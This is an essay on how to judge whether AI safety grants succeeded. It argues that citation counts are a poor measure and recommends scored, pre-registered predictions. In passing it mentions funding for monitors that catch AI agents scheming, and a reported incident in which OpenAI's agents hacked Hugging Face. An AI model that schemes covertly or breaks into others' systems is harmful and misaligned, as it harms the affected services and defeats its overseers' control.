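# Judging whether AI safety grants paid off, without counting citations

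## What AI safety grants pay for and what is known of their results

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, either through misuse or by acting in ways their developers did not intend. Researchers test what models can do, study their inner workings and build safeguards. Others draft laws, company rules and international agreements. AI companies fund some of this work, and grants from foundations, wealthy individuals and governments fund much of the rest. Donors gave the field around $9 million in 2017, according to 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*, and in 2026 a single funder plans to spend over $1 billion. (That funder is also the main backer of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity.) It is much harder to find out whether the earlier grants did any good than to find out how large they were.

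### The funders

The largest funder by a wide margin is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. Its staff usually seek out grantees instead of waiting for applications. Its grants range from $12,000 to $160 million, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026).

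The Long-Term Future Fund made relatively small grants, many of them to individuals and new projects. From 2017 it made more than 820 grants totalling just under $35 million, an average of a little over $40,000 each. Its managers stepped down in August 2026 and closed it. EA Funds, which had hosted it, replaced it with the Transformative AI Fund, which has a similar remit and a new team.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) mainly distributes the money of Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Moskovitz joined as a second funder in 2026. Part-time "recommenders", twelve this year, read the applications and advise on how much each applicant should get. Manifund is a website where people post funding proposals publicly. Experts called "regrantors" choose which proposals to fund, each from a budget of donors' money. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, is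 a new funder with a very large endowment.

| Funder | AI safety giving, 2025 | Expected, 2026 | Full-time staff on AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1B | 75 |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250M | 3 |
| SFF | $35M | $64M | 10 |
| Manifund | $6M | $8M | 2 |
| Long-Term Future Fund, then Transformative AI Fund | $1.2M | $4M | 1 |

These are Manifund's estimates, and many are best guesses from public information. Governments also fund programmes. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project is a fund of over £27 million, to which AI companies and foundations also contribute. In the United States, the military research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation jointly run AI Forge, which offers universities awards of about $1.5 million for a year's work.

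### Outputs, outcomes and counterfactual impact

In an invented example of the sort of grant the Long-Term Future Fund used to make, a newcomer to AI safety gets six months' salary. She writes three forum posts in that time and then joins an AI company.

The posts are *outputs*, things a grantee produced, and the job is an *outcome*, a change in the world that followed. A *retrospective* is an evaluation done after a grant's results could have appeared, which in her case is perhaps a year after the last payment. Someone who checked in the second month would find no posts and no job, but it would be too early to tell whether the grant had worked.

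*Counterfactual impact* is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the grant. If the grantee would otherwise have stayed in her old career, her posts and her new job both count in full. But if she had savings and would have written the same posts anyway and joined the same company three months later, the grant's only effect was to let her start the job three months earlier. An evaluator can read the posts and confirm the job, but cannot observe what she would have done if the fund had turned her down.

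### What the money buys and where results turn up

Research projects are the most familiar kind of grant. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 of them, which shared more than $5 million from a fund set up jointly by AI companies and philanthropies. One went to Apollo Research, a safety lab, for monitors that try to catch AI agents scheming, meaning covertly pursuing their own aims. Such projects may produce code just as easily as a conference paper. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists $50,000 for Inspect Evals, a collection of ready-made tests for AI models, and about $18,000 to maintain TransformerLens, a software library for studying what happens inside language models. To judge whether those two grants paid off, an evaluator would have to find out who uses the software.

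Grants to individuals mostly pay for their time. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, began making grants at scale only in 2026. By 1 November, according to Manifund's figures, it had awarded 95 career transition grants averaging about $59,000 and 1,181 "rapid" grants averaging about $3,000. A few months' salary leads to posts, half-finished projects that someone else picks up, and above all jobs, which may begin well after any final report the funder asks for. It seldom leads to a journal article within the grant period.

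With training programmes the delay is longer. In 2019 Coefficient Giving made its first grant to what became MATS, a programme that pairs aspiring safety researchers with mentors. The grant was $250,000 for what was then a side project, and the first cohort had five fellows. MATS now runs several cohorts a year, each of around 100 people. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger cites MATS's own report that over 80% of alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. That is impressive, but it includes alumni who would have found such jobs without MATS. An evaluator in 2020 would have had almost no evidence to judge the grant by. Grants in this category have since become far larger. Kairos, founded in 2024 to bring more people into the field, has raised $50 million from Coefficient Giving for two years.

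Other grants cover an organisation's running costs, so their results are whatever the organisation goes on to do. Redwood Research, a technical lab, received $36 million from Coefficient Giving in November 2025. The following July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a hub where developers share AI models, and OpenAI brought in Redwood as one of two main outside groups to analyse the breach (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). A grant proposal could not have listed this work in advance, and it would not show up in a count of papers. Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving and so is not a neutral judge, told Smith that infrastructure like Redwood clearly would not exist without philanthropy. He is probably right, but a claim about philanthropy as a whole does not show what any one grant added. Shared funding makes that harder to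 work out. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* lists five principal supporters of one research organisation, and each of them could put the same achievement in its annual report.

Policy grants pay for think tanks, advocacy and fellowships. Their results appear in bills, agency guidance and government appointments, which usually have several other causes too. 80,000 Hours describes a case in which a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving suggested that the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group, start a fellowship in practical policy skills. The institute had already considered one, and the advice and money persuaded it to go ahead. The grant mattered, but a fellowship might have come about later without it.

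### How little is public

Even the record of payments is incomplete. Manifund found, while compiling its bulletin, that Coefficient Giving's public database omits its largest AI safety grant, $160 million to a new alignment research organisation called Resolution, and a recent award of more than $70 million to Redwood. The OpenAI Foundation said in June 2026 that it was finalising AI safety and resilience grants, but it had not published a list of them by 1 November. About 123 of the Long-Term Future Fund's grants, worth $4.9 million, are missing from its public database, and its last narrative report on its grants covers the period to March 2024.

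Information about results is even scarcer. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (Hazell, 2026), a former Coefficient Giving grantmaker vouches for the field's track record but concedes that many of the most impressive wins he knows of are too sensitive to describe. He admits that what remains amounts to "trust me bro". There are decent reasons for this secrecy, especially in policy work, where publicity can undo what a grantee achieved, but outsiders cannot tell whether the undisclosed successes are real.

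Funders' published evidence is mostly about successes such as MATS and Redwood. Grantmakers told 80,000 Hours that they regretted certain grants, some because they were misjudged and others because they did harm, such as advocacy that provoked a political backlash. The article doesn't identify these grants, so a reader can't compare them with the successes to estimate a failure rate. That rate may matter little if results are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that a few grants produce most of the total value. EA Funds expects this of its new fund, with most grants achieving little or nothing and an occasional large success making up for the rest. The case for the funders then depends on a handful of successes, and someone has to check that the grants caused them.

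Manifund is the most open of the funders here. It lists 331 regrants worth $5.1 million, often with the regrantor's reasons, and its *Reviewing AI safety regranting* revisits some that its staff thought great and others that fitted the programme badly. Long-Term Future Fund grants were also the subject of an early outside retrospective. Fund managers have acknowledged that the field needs more public retrospectives, but large funders leave most of their internal analyses unpublished, a practice their critics dispute. Donors cannot easily turn to a third party for evaluations either. Giving What We Can, which vets funds for donors, says in *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* that it would have preferred to complete several evaluations of funds in this area in 2026, and that it cannot apply its assessment of the Long-Term Future Fund to the successor.

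### More money than people to give it away

All this matters more as the sums grow. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (recruiting and training people for the field) in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. (The $409 million in the table covers a somewhat different set of programmes.) Funding from the thirteen funders that Manifund profiles totals roughly $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026, with some double counting because funders also give through one another. *Anthropic's ownership is like 10% founder*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates about $1.6 billion for 2026, using a stricter definition of what counts.

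More grant money may come from the founders and employees of Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, which listed its shares on 19 November 2026. Its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, a pledge worth $112 billion at the offer price (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). Many employees also plan to give but cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring. Nobody knows how much of this money will reach AI safety, since global health and animal welfare groups are courting the same donors. The company has also set aside 5% of its shares for a public benefit fund, but it intends to keep much of its own safety research in-house (Olson, 2026, *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*).

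People who can investigate grants are in much shorter supply. In March 2026 Hazell estimated, with low confidence, that 30 to 60 people worldwide did this work for AI safety. At Coefficient Giving he had regularly seen his team reject or delay proposals that plausibly deserved money because nobody had time to assess them. Coefficient Giving also names staff time as its main constraint. It has begun training junior grantmakers through a MATS fellowship and has cut back on checking before it pays. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the investigator. An initial $10 million for an institute to draw top mathematicians into AI safety went through 12 days after the first conversation.

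Grants that get lighter checks beforehand would seem to need heavier checks afterwards, but the same few people who investigate new grants also have to review the old ones. If an investigator moves tens of millions of dollars a year, a month spent reviewing old grants delays a lot of new funding, and is worth it only if the findings change where later grants go.

Some newer projects try to overcome the shortage by working publicly. On 29 June 2026 grantmaking.ai, a platform on which people can apply for funding, review applicants or back projects themselves, opened a $1 million round of grants between $5,000 and $50,000. Three reviewers assessed the applications, most of which were public (Brooks, 2026, *$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai*). The round drew 581 applications and funded 33 projects, with an average grant of $30,303. The organisers' retrospective, published on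 14 August, can show how the process ran, but it came within weeks of the last award, too early to show what the grantees achieved. The Transformative AI Fund has promised quarterly reports that assess impact, with the first due before the end of 2026.

For the same reason, nobody can yet judge this summer's grants. The grants old enough to judge date from years when rejected applicants had few other funders to turn to. Today another funder might well step in, so strong results from 2019 could overstate what the same kind of grant achieves now. 80,000 Hours partly disagrees, arguing that philanthropy is not an efficient market, that promising projects still go unnoticed, and that a founder who waits too long for money may take another job. Both effects are plausible, and their relative size probably differs between a well-known lab and a newcomer asking for six months' salary.

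## Why citation counts are a poor measure of these grants

A common way to judge research funding is to count the papers that grantees published and how often other researchers cited them. People who study science funding call this *bibliometric evaluation*. Its main advantage is that the data already exist. Evaluators have used it to answer questions about whether medical research grants work, and the reasons it worked there help explain why it works badly for AI safety.

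### What citations can show about medical grants

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research, has a panel of scientists score each application for its standard research grant. It mostly funds applications in order of score until the money runs out. In *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity*, Jacob and Lefgren (2011) used applications from 1980 to 2000 to compare scientists whose scores fell on either side of the funding line. Scientists close to the line on both sides should be much alike, so a later gap in their publications probably comes from the money. A grant worth roughly $1.7 million led to about one extra publication over the next five years, an increase of 7%.

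That sounds like terrible value. But many of the scientists who missed out probably found money elsewhere. If so, the comparison shows what an NIH grant adds to whatever else a good scientist can raise, and it understates what research funding does for someone with no alternative. (The same design has given different answers for scientists at the start of their careers, which a later section covers.)

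In *Incentives and Creativity*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011) studied whether the terms of a grant matter. They followed only about 70 scientists appointed as investigators by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large American charity. The institute tolerates early failure and lets its investigators change direction, while NIH grants have shorter review cycles and deliverables fixed in advance. They compared the investigators with roughly 400 winners of prestigious early-career prizes, weighted so that the two groups had similar records before the appointments, and looked at how each group's output changed afterwards. A Hughes appointment raised total publications by 39% and the number of papers in the top 1% by citations by 96%. The Hughes investigators also had more flops, judged against their own earlier work. Matching on past records cannot rule out that the institute spotted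 promise that the records did not show, but it would be hard for that alone to explain a near-doubling of top papers.

Citations can also serve as a check on the people who pick the grants, though the evidence here is more contested. An earlier analysis of more than 130,000 NIH grants compared applicants with similar records whom the same panel had assessed in the same year. A peer review score one standard deviation worse (about ten percentile points) went with 15% fewer citations and 7% fewer publications. *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (Fang, Bowen and Casadevall, 2016) reanalyzed the data using only the 102,740 grants with percentile scores of 20 or better, because the NIH now seldom funds grants with worse scores. Within this group, scores accounted for about 1% of the variation in citations. Of the 1,987 grants with the best possible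 score, 334 drew no citations.

Both findings can be true because, with 100,000 grants, a difference in averages shows up clearly even when it is almost useless for predicting how any one grant will turn out. Fang and colleagues concluded that reviewers cannot rank good proposals, and that the NIH might as well choose at random among the top 20%. It is also possible that reviewers can rank them and citations are too noisy to show it. The re-analysis can't distinguish between these explanations because it measures success only by publications and citations.

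So even here, citations say little about a single grant. They became informative in these studies because several favourable conditions held:

- Nearly everything the grantees produced appeared as journal articles in a public index. NIH-funded articles also name the grant that paid for them, so a computer can match papers to grants.
- The researchers under comparison had similar citation habits. In the analysis of review scores they had even gone before the same panel in the same year.
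- The samples were large. The Hughes sample was the exception, and it had long publication records and a very large effect to make up for its size.
- Years had passed, so the papers had had time to collect citations.
- Citations roughly tracked what the funder wanted. A biomedical paper that other biomedical scientists build on is close to what the NIH means to buy, though not the whole of it. The analysts of the review scores would have preferred to link grants to patients' health and survival, and found that too difficult.

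AI safety grants do badly on every one of these, although some of the problems are easier to fix than others.

### The attempt to count citations in AI safety

Two volunteers, Riedel and Deibel (2020), tried to bring this kind of counting to the field with their *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*. (TAI is "transformative AI", meaning AI powerful enough to change society on the scale of an industrial revolution.) Their main aim was to help donors assess organisations by their research. They set out to include nearly all formally presented research, such as articles, books and white papers, from 17 organisations with at least a partial focus on safety. For 2016 to 2020 this came to about 360 items. They also covered, less completely, around 570 others, including older papers, blog posts and work from elsewhere. A program fetched citation counts from Google Scholar, Google's index of academic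 writing.

When several organisations contributed to a paper, Riedel and Deibel gave each an equal share of the paper and its citations. They knew this was wrong for almost any individual paper, but they had no practical way to do better. The totals differed so much between organisations that the charts needed a second, magnified row to make the smaller totals visible.

They also told readers not to rely on those charts. They wrote that the drawbacks of measuring research by counting papers or citations "are massive". In their view, a citation count shows at best how much discussion a paper received, and heavy discussion is no better a guide to importance in research than it is on Twitter.

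Riedel and Deibel's own data support their point. The number of technical safety papers from the 17 organisations fell from 73 in 2019 to 50 in 2020, a drop of almost a third. Across all organisations, it fell from 92 to 82. With web content included, the number rose from 125 to 161. A donor who saw only the first pair of numbers might well have decided that the field was shrinking. Riedel and Deibel could not explain the pattern. The pandemic may have played a part, researchers may have moved to blogs, or the newest papers may have been missing from the lists that organisations sent in. A blog post is also usually a smaller piece of work than a paper, and their selection of posts was haphazard. They declined to draw a conclusion and, as a precaution, dropped a planned analysis of how each organisation's output had changed.

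### Work that leaves no citations

Much of the field's thinking appears on forums, mainly LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum. Of the 358 web items in the 2020 database, 161 were posts from those two sites and the Effective Altruism Forum. Google Scholar does not collect citations for such posts, so a post could change the research plans of a dozen people and still have no citation count. Forum votes and reviews might serve as a substitute, but they have their own problems.

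Other work never becomes public. By 2020, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest organisations in the field, no longer published its research by default. Apart from some blog posts, its only 2020 entries in the database were papers that had been available as preprints (drafts released before formal publication) for several years. The count for 2020 therefore reflected only old work. It didn't cover the research MIRI was doing at the time, so it can't be used to judge whether that research was any good.

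Citation counts miss even more of what happens inside AI companies. Suppose a grantee develops a monitor for AI agents and a company adopts it internally. The company has no reason to write a paper about that, and if it does, the paper may come out long afterwards. The adoption is a far better outcome than a citation, but evaluators have to learn of it some other way. The same is true of advice to a government department or a newcomer's move into a safety job. Citations reflect some use of software, since some users of a library such as TransformerLens will cite it in a paper, but an engineer who uses it at work usually won't.

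Even published papers can be hard to trace to the grant that paid for them. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which supports university researchers with services and money, did not require them to acknowledge its help, so Riedel and Deibel warned that the papers under its name represented only one part of its impact. Evaluators can find NIH-funded papers by searching for a grant number, but they may have to ask an independent researcher which papers came out of a six-month salary grant.

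These gaps are uneven, so an evaluator can't treat the visible papers as a fair sample of the rest of the work. A university group publishes most of what it does, an independent researcher may write only forum posts, and a policy adviser may publish nothing. Ranking their grants by citations will largely rank the grantees by how academic they are.

### No natural comparison group

Citation habits differ widely between fields. The *Leiden Manifesto* (Hicks, Wouters and colleagues, 2015), a set of ten principles for using research metrics, gives the example of journal impact factors, which measure the average number of citations a journal's recent articles receive in a year. The top mathematics journals score around 3 and the top cell biology journals around 30. The index matters too, since the same computer scientist can have a much higher citation score in Google Scholar than in the Web of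 Science, an older commercial index.

AI safety includes machine learning, decision theory, international relations, law and some philosophy. Machine learning is a vast field whose researchers cite each other heavily, so a middling paper on making image classifiers more robust can easily draw more citations than an excellent one on treaty verification. The standard remedy is to rank each paper against others from the same field and year. Hicks and Wouters recommend using percentiles, which weight a paper by whether it falls in the top 1%, 10% or 20%. But someone has to decide which field a paper belongs to. If safety counts as its own field, it is so small that the top 1% of the 92 technical papers Riedel and Deibel found for 2019 is a single paper.

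People also disagree about which papers count as AI safety research. Soon after the database appeared, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, pointed out that it included AugMix, a 2019 paper whose first author was Dan Hendrycks, but left out another Hendrycks paper from the same year with four times as many citations. The omitted paper, on how well image classifiers handle corrupted images, would have topped the 2019 list by a wide margin. Steinhardt thought the main difference was that AugMix had co-authors at DeepMind, one of the 17 organisations. He believed this sort of bias hurt junior PhD students most, and acknowledged that he wasn't impartial, because the researchers he had in mind included close colleagues.

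Riedel added the missing paper but expected to remove it at the next review. His test was whether a paper would probably have existed even if nobody had worried about transformative AI, and he guessed that this one would have. Steinhardt replied that most of the listed papers from DeepMind and from a safety centre at Berkeley would fail the same test. Riedel largely agreed about DeepMind, and said he would rather remove such papers than add every similar one. The reasonable position is probably somewhere between the two, but the disagreement had little to do with the papers' quality. Which paper counted as the most-cited safety paper of 2019 depended on a judgement about motives, and Riedel, by his own account a layman in the subject, had to make it in his spare time.

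Even a funder that looks only at its own grantees has to choose a comparison group to judge whether 40 citations is a lot.

### Too few grants and too little time

Citations are spread very unevenly across grants. In the analysis of review scores, the median NIH grant received 116 citations, the mean was 291, and the standard deviation was 574. With this much variation, citation counts for small groups of grants differ a great deal by luck.

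A rough calculation shows how much. Suppose a funder wants to know whether one type of grant yields 20% more citations than another, and its grants vary as much as the NIH's. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance, it needs

*n* ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (574 / 58)² ≈ 1,500

grants of each type, where 58 is 20% of the mean. The Long-Term Future Fund made a little over 820 grants in its whole existence, and many of those were never meant to produce papers. Careful analysts would adjust for field, year and the grantee's past record, or work with percentiles, and could manage with far fewer. But the first round of the AI Safety Fund had 11 grantees. No adjustment will rescue a comparison within a group of that size, unless one kind of grant is several times as productive as the other.

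Small grant schemes in other fields have the same problem. *The Impact of Funding through the RF President's Grants for Young Scientists* (Saygitov, 2014) evaluated a Russian grant competition in medicine, using a sample of 24 funded applicants at the junior level and 22 at the senior level. Saygitov had to draw on studies from other countries to say much about the effect of such grants, and AI safety has no similar set of studies to draw on.

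The other constraint is time, which works against some projects more than others. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2016), in *Bias against novelty in science*, tracked citations to 1,056,936 research articles published in 2001. They measured an article's novelty by looking in its reference list for pairs of journals that no earlier article had cited together, giving more weight to pairs from distant subjects. Only 11% of articles had any new pair. They called an article highly novel if its score was in the top 1% of its field.

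In the first three years, these highly novel articles were less likely than conventional ones to be among the most cited in their field. From the fourth year they were more likely to be, and the gap kept growing. Over 14 years, their odds of reaching the top 1% by citations were 40% higher. Moderately novel articles took at least nine years to pull ahead. A funder who checked citations at year three would have concluded that its adventurous grants had done worse than its safe ones, but would have concluded the opposite from the same articles at year 14.

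It is uncertain how far this applies to AI safety. AI researchers post preprints within days of finishing, and ideas spread much faster than they did in 2001, so the delay may well be shorter. But a new field has few people who could cite the work, and papers that start a new line of research may get few citations until more people join. Counting citations over 14 years would mean waiting until 2040 to judge this year's grants. Even a delay of two or three years would be a problem, because so much of the funding is recent that few of the papers it paid for have appeared.

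Raw totals make the problem worse by favouring older papers. Riedel and Deibel could see how many citations each paper had but not when it had received them, so they could not compare a 2017 paper with a 2019 one at the same age. That comparison requires dated citations, which some other indexes provide.

### Who cites the work, and why

Citations come from anyone who finds a paper useful, and in AI many of those people are trying to make systems more capable. This is the hardest problem with citation counts, and it would remain even if every paper were in an index and a decade had passed.

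The best example is *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), by Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind. They trained AI systems by having people pick the better of two short clips of the system's behaviour. They wanted a way to convey goals that are hard to write as a formula, which is a central safety problem. The method later became a standard step in turning language models into chatbots, and the paper drew thousands of citations. Some safety researchers count the method as a success for the field, since it makes models follow instructions and refuse some harmful requests. Others think it mostly sped up the commercial race. A funder can't tell from the citation count which group is right. If the critics are, the most-cited papers might include some that a safety funder would rather not have paid for.

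Riedel and Deibel noticed a milder form of this. Papers on the border of the field, such as those on self-driving cars or on explaining how neural networks reach their outputs, have wider audiences and can dominate the counts. They suggested that readers start at the top of the list and skip any paper they thought wasn't focused enough on transformative AI. That is sensible advice for choosing what to read, but it doesn't produce a score for judging grants.

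A more careful evaluator could count only the citations from other safety papers. Riedel said he would need to know which citations these were before inferring from citations that a paper was notable, but that checking this for many papers was not feasible for him. Wang and colleagues also found that highly novel articles were more likely to become top-cited in other fields but not necessarily in their own. Excluding citations from outside safety would therefore remove those by capabilities researchers, but also those by some of the readers most likely to recognise an unusual paper early. The evaluator could avoid filtering by field by reading a sample of the citing papers to see whether researchers used the work, disputed it or listed it in passing, but that would no longer be counting citations.

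AI is also changing what publication and citation counts mean. A language model can draft a paper and fill in its reference list, so both papers and citations take less work to produce than when the NIH studies appeared. A citation used to suggest that a person had at least come across the work, but it is weaker evidence of that if a model added it while drafting. It is unclear how much this has distorted counts in AI safety, but comparisons between papers from before and after these tools became common need caution.

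Language models have made the data easier to gather. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* describes a far larger database than Riedel and Deibel's, built by a newcomer to the field as one of two projects picked up in about a month. It is meant to let an AI working on a particular problem decide which papers are worth a closer look. A similar system could sort thousands of citing papers by how they use a grantee's work, which Riedel had no time to do. Someone would need to check a sample of the model's classifications by hand, and the forum posts and company work would still be missing.

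### What a funder can still use citations for

Citations do have one virtue that AI safety funders should take seriously, which is that anyone can look them up. A funder can choose which stories to tell in its annual report, but it can't easily make hundreds of strangers cite a paper. If a grantmaker says that a university group has transformed its subfield, but hardly anyone outside the group has cited its papers after six years, a sceptical donor can learn something useful with almost no effort.

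Researchers can manipulate citation counts more easily than funders can, especially once money depends on them. In the 1990s Australia began to fund university research partly by the number of papers published. Universities could calculate how much each paper in a refereed journal earned them, which by 2000 was 800 Australian dollars. According to Hicks and Wouters, the number of papers rose, but they appeared in less-cited journals, which suggests that quality fell. If a large AI safety funder announced that it would judge grantees by citations, some would presumably move towards popular machine learning topics and away from forum posts, unglamorous software and confidential advice, which would be a bad result for a funder who cares about preventing harm.

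Neither of the two well-known declarations that funders sometimes cite against metrics tells them to ignore citations. DORA's *San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment*, which a group of journal editors and publishers began at a meeting in December 2012, mainly criticizes the journal impact factor. A few heavily cited articles can pull up a journal's average, so the average is a poor guide to any one article. Signatories agree not to use such journal-based figures as a stand-in for the quality of a paper or a scientist, including in funding decisions. But the declaration also encourages publishers to offer metrics for individual articles, and researchers to use a range of them as evidence of impact. It tells funders that a paper's content matters much more than publication metrics. It also advises them to consider datasets, software and influence on policy and practice, which suits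 AI safety well.

The *Leiden Manifesto* gives more practical advice. Hicks and Wouters want numbers to support expert judgement, never replace it, and they think numbers can help expose reviewers' biases. A small funder could easily follow several of their principles. One is to let grantees check the data about themselves, which would have caught some of the omissions in the 2020 database. Another is to avoid false precision. They object to impact factors with three decimal places, and would surely object to ranking two safety labs on a gap of a dozen citations.

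Within those limits, citations suit some AI safety grants fairly well. A grant to a professor for conference papers is the obvious case. The papers will be public, there are plenty of similar papers to compare them with, and influence on other academics is a large part of what the funder is paying for. The same is true of government programmes for universities, such as the American AI Forge awards. Evaluators of medical research still use citations. *Indirect costs and scientific impact at NIMH*, a recent analysis of 5,143 US mental health grants, compares institutions' overhead rates with their publications, citations and patents. A rate ten percentage points higher was associated with about 30 more citations per project, though the paper acknowledges that the value of such a difference is hard to interpret.

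For academic grants like these, a sensible evaluator would wait at least four or five years, compare each paper with others of the same age and topic, and read a few of the papers that cite it. A low count is then a reason to look more closely, not proof that the grant failed, since 17% of the NIH's best-scored grants drew no citations. For a career grant, a policy fellowship or a tool that companies use privately, the citation count is close to meaningless and is better left out. Hicks and Wouters advise funders to state a programme's goals at the start and choose indicators that fit them. A funder that follows this advice has to decide which kind of grant it is making before it pays, when it does not yet know which measure will make the result look best.

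## Writing down the expected results before the money goes out

Clinical trials suggest that researchers find more successes when they can choose the measure afterwards. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) reviewed 55 large trials of heart drugs and dietary supplements funded by a US government institute. None of the 30 trials published before 2000 had publicly registered its main outcome in advance, and 17 found a benefit. All 25 later trials had registered theirs, and only 2 found a benefit.

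Twelve of those 25 trials found a significant improvement in some other measure of heart health. If the researchers had been free to present that measure as the main one, almost half of the trials could have looked like successes. Registration may not explain the whole drop, since other things also changed around 2000, and there may have been fewer good new heart drugs to test. But it explains much more of the drop than the alternatives Kaplan and Irvin checked, such as tougher comparison treatments.

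An AI safety grant can be measured in even more ways than a drug trial. After six months' salary, a newcomer may have written posts, met useful people, found a job or learned that research doesn't suit her, and a sympathetic grantmaker can call any of these a success without being dishonest. Once people know how something turned out, they tend to feel that it was always likely. Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler (2022) reproduced this effect, known as hindsight bias, in two kinds of experiment in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*. A grantmaker who remembers having high hopes for a successful grant may have given it a one in three chance at the time.

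A record of expected results is useful only if someone later compares it with the actual results. *Transparency and reporting characteristics of COVID-19 randomized controlled trials* found that 104 of 212 trials of COVID-19 treatments reported a different main outcome from the one they had registered, and only 16 of the reports justified the change.

A funder can write down the results it expects without making them a condition of the grant. This answers the reasonable objection that good research changes direction. The Hughes investigators in the previous section did well partly because nobody held them to fixed deliverables, and Redwood's funders could not have predicted that OpenAI would ask it to analyse a breach. The grantee can abandon the plan, and the evaluator can still count an unexpected result, as long as they list it as unexpected in the retrospective. If all of a funder's best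 results were unexpected, it has learned something about how to choose grants.

### From a vague aim to a statement someone can score

Suppose a fund is about to pay an invented grantee's salary for the first half of 2027. A grantmaker might write:

> The grantee will make meaningful progress on monitoring AI agents and establish herself in the field.

Two colleagues who read her posts in 2028 could disagree about whether this had come true, and both would have a case. It also has no date, so it can never be false, because she might still establish herself next year. A better version is:

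> If we fund the grantee, there is a 65% chance that on 31 December 2027 she will hold a paid job, at least half-time, whose published description is mainly AI safety research. If we turn her down, the chance is 45%. We will check her employer's website or email her. If we can't find out, we will score the prediction as false.

Anyone could score this, including someone who has never met her. The probability tells a later reader how surprised to be, which "likely" would not, since one colleague may take it to mean 55% and another 90%. The second probability records what the grantmaker believed the grant would add, here 20 percentage points. It is only a guess, but it is at least a guess from before anyone knew the result. (The same discipline applies to a training programme, which should fix its outcome measures before a cohort starts.)

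Real predictions can often be checked only in part. One grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called, predicted that a grantee would "play a lead role" in securing more than 20 pledges from companies to stop using eggs from caged hens. The pledges are easy to count, but whether the grantee played a lead role is a matter of opinion.

### Open Philanthropy's 2,850 predictions

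Open Philanthropy ran the largest published test of this practice. Its staff began attaching probabilities to grants around 2016. Muehlhauser (2016) reports in *Efforts to Improve the Accuracy of Our Judgments and Forecasts* that they at first made little effort to ensure that anyone could measure the results later. The form for recommending a grant came to include an optional table with columns for the probability, the prediction, the date and, later, the score. Staff typically spent seconds or minutes filling it in.

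By March 2022 they had made 2,850 predictions, about one for every $1 million granted. Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, analysed the 743 that had come due and been scored as true or false. He first looked at *calibration*, meaning how closely the stated probabilities match the share of predictions that come true. If a grantmaker is well calibrated, about 70% of the events she calls 70% likely will happen.

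| Stated probability | Predictions scored | Came true |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 44 | 5 (11%) |
| 10–20% | 42 | 10 (24%) |
| 20–30% | 73 | 20 (27%) |
| 30–40% | 60 | 24 (40%) |
| 40–50% | 151 | 69 (46%) |
| 50–60% | 100 | 64 (64%) |
| 60–70% | 130 | 86 (66%) |
| 70–80% | 94 | 65 (69%) |
| 80–90% | 41 | 34 (83%) |
| Over 90% | 8 | 5 (63%) |

This is quite good for guesses that took a minute. The exception is the last row, where events that grantmakers thought almost certain happened only slightly more than half the time. Eight predictions is a tiny sample, but if the events were independent and each really had a 95% chance, three or more failures would occur less than 1% of the time. Prieto advised his colleagues to lower the number when something felt almost certain.

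### What a Brier score of 0.217 means

Calibration alone is a weak test. Since about half of the events in the table happened, a grantmaker could have answered 50% to every question and been almost perfectly calibrated without telling anyone anything. The Brier score also takes account of whether a forecaster can tell likely events from unlikely ones. It is the average squared gap between the forecast and the result:

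Brier score = (1/*n*) × Σ (*p* − *y*)²

Here *n* is the number of predictions, *p* is the stated probability, and *y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Always being certain and right scores 0, always being certain and wrong scores 1, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. Open Philanthropy's average was 0.217.

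In the slides for a talk he gave in June, Prieto (2022), in *How accurate are Open Phil's predictions?*, broke the score into three parts:

miscalibration − resolution + uncertainty = 0.004 − 0.037 + 0.250 = 0.217

The last term, 0.250, depends only on how often the events happened. It is the score a forecaster would get by predicting that overall rate every time, and it equals *b* × (1 − *b*), where *b* is the rate. Of the 743 events, 382 happened, or 51%, and 0.51 × 0.49 is 0.250. The term is largest when the rate is 50%, so by this measure Open Philanthropy's questions were about as hard as they could be.

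Miscalibration is the average squared gap, across groups of forecasts, between the probability forecasters stated and how often the events happened. A value of 0.004 means a typical gap of about six percentage points.

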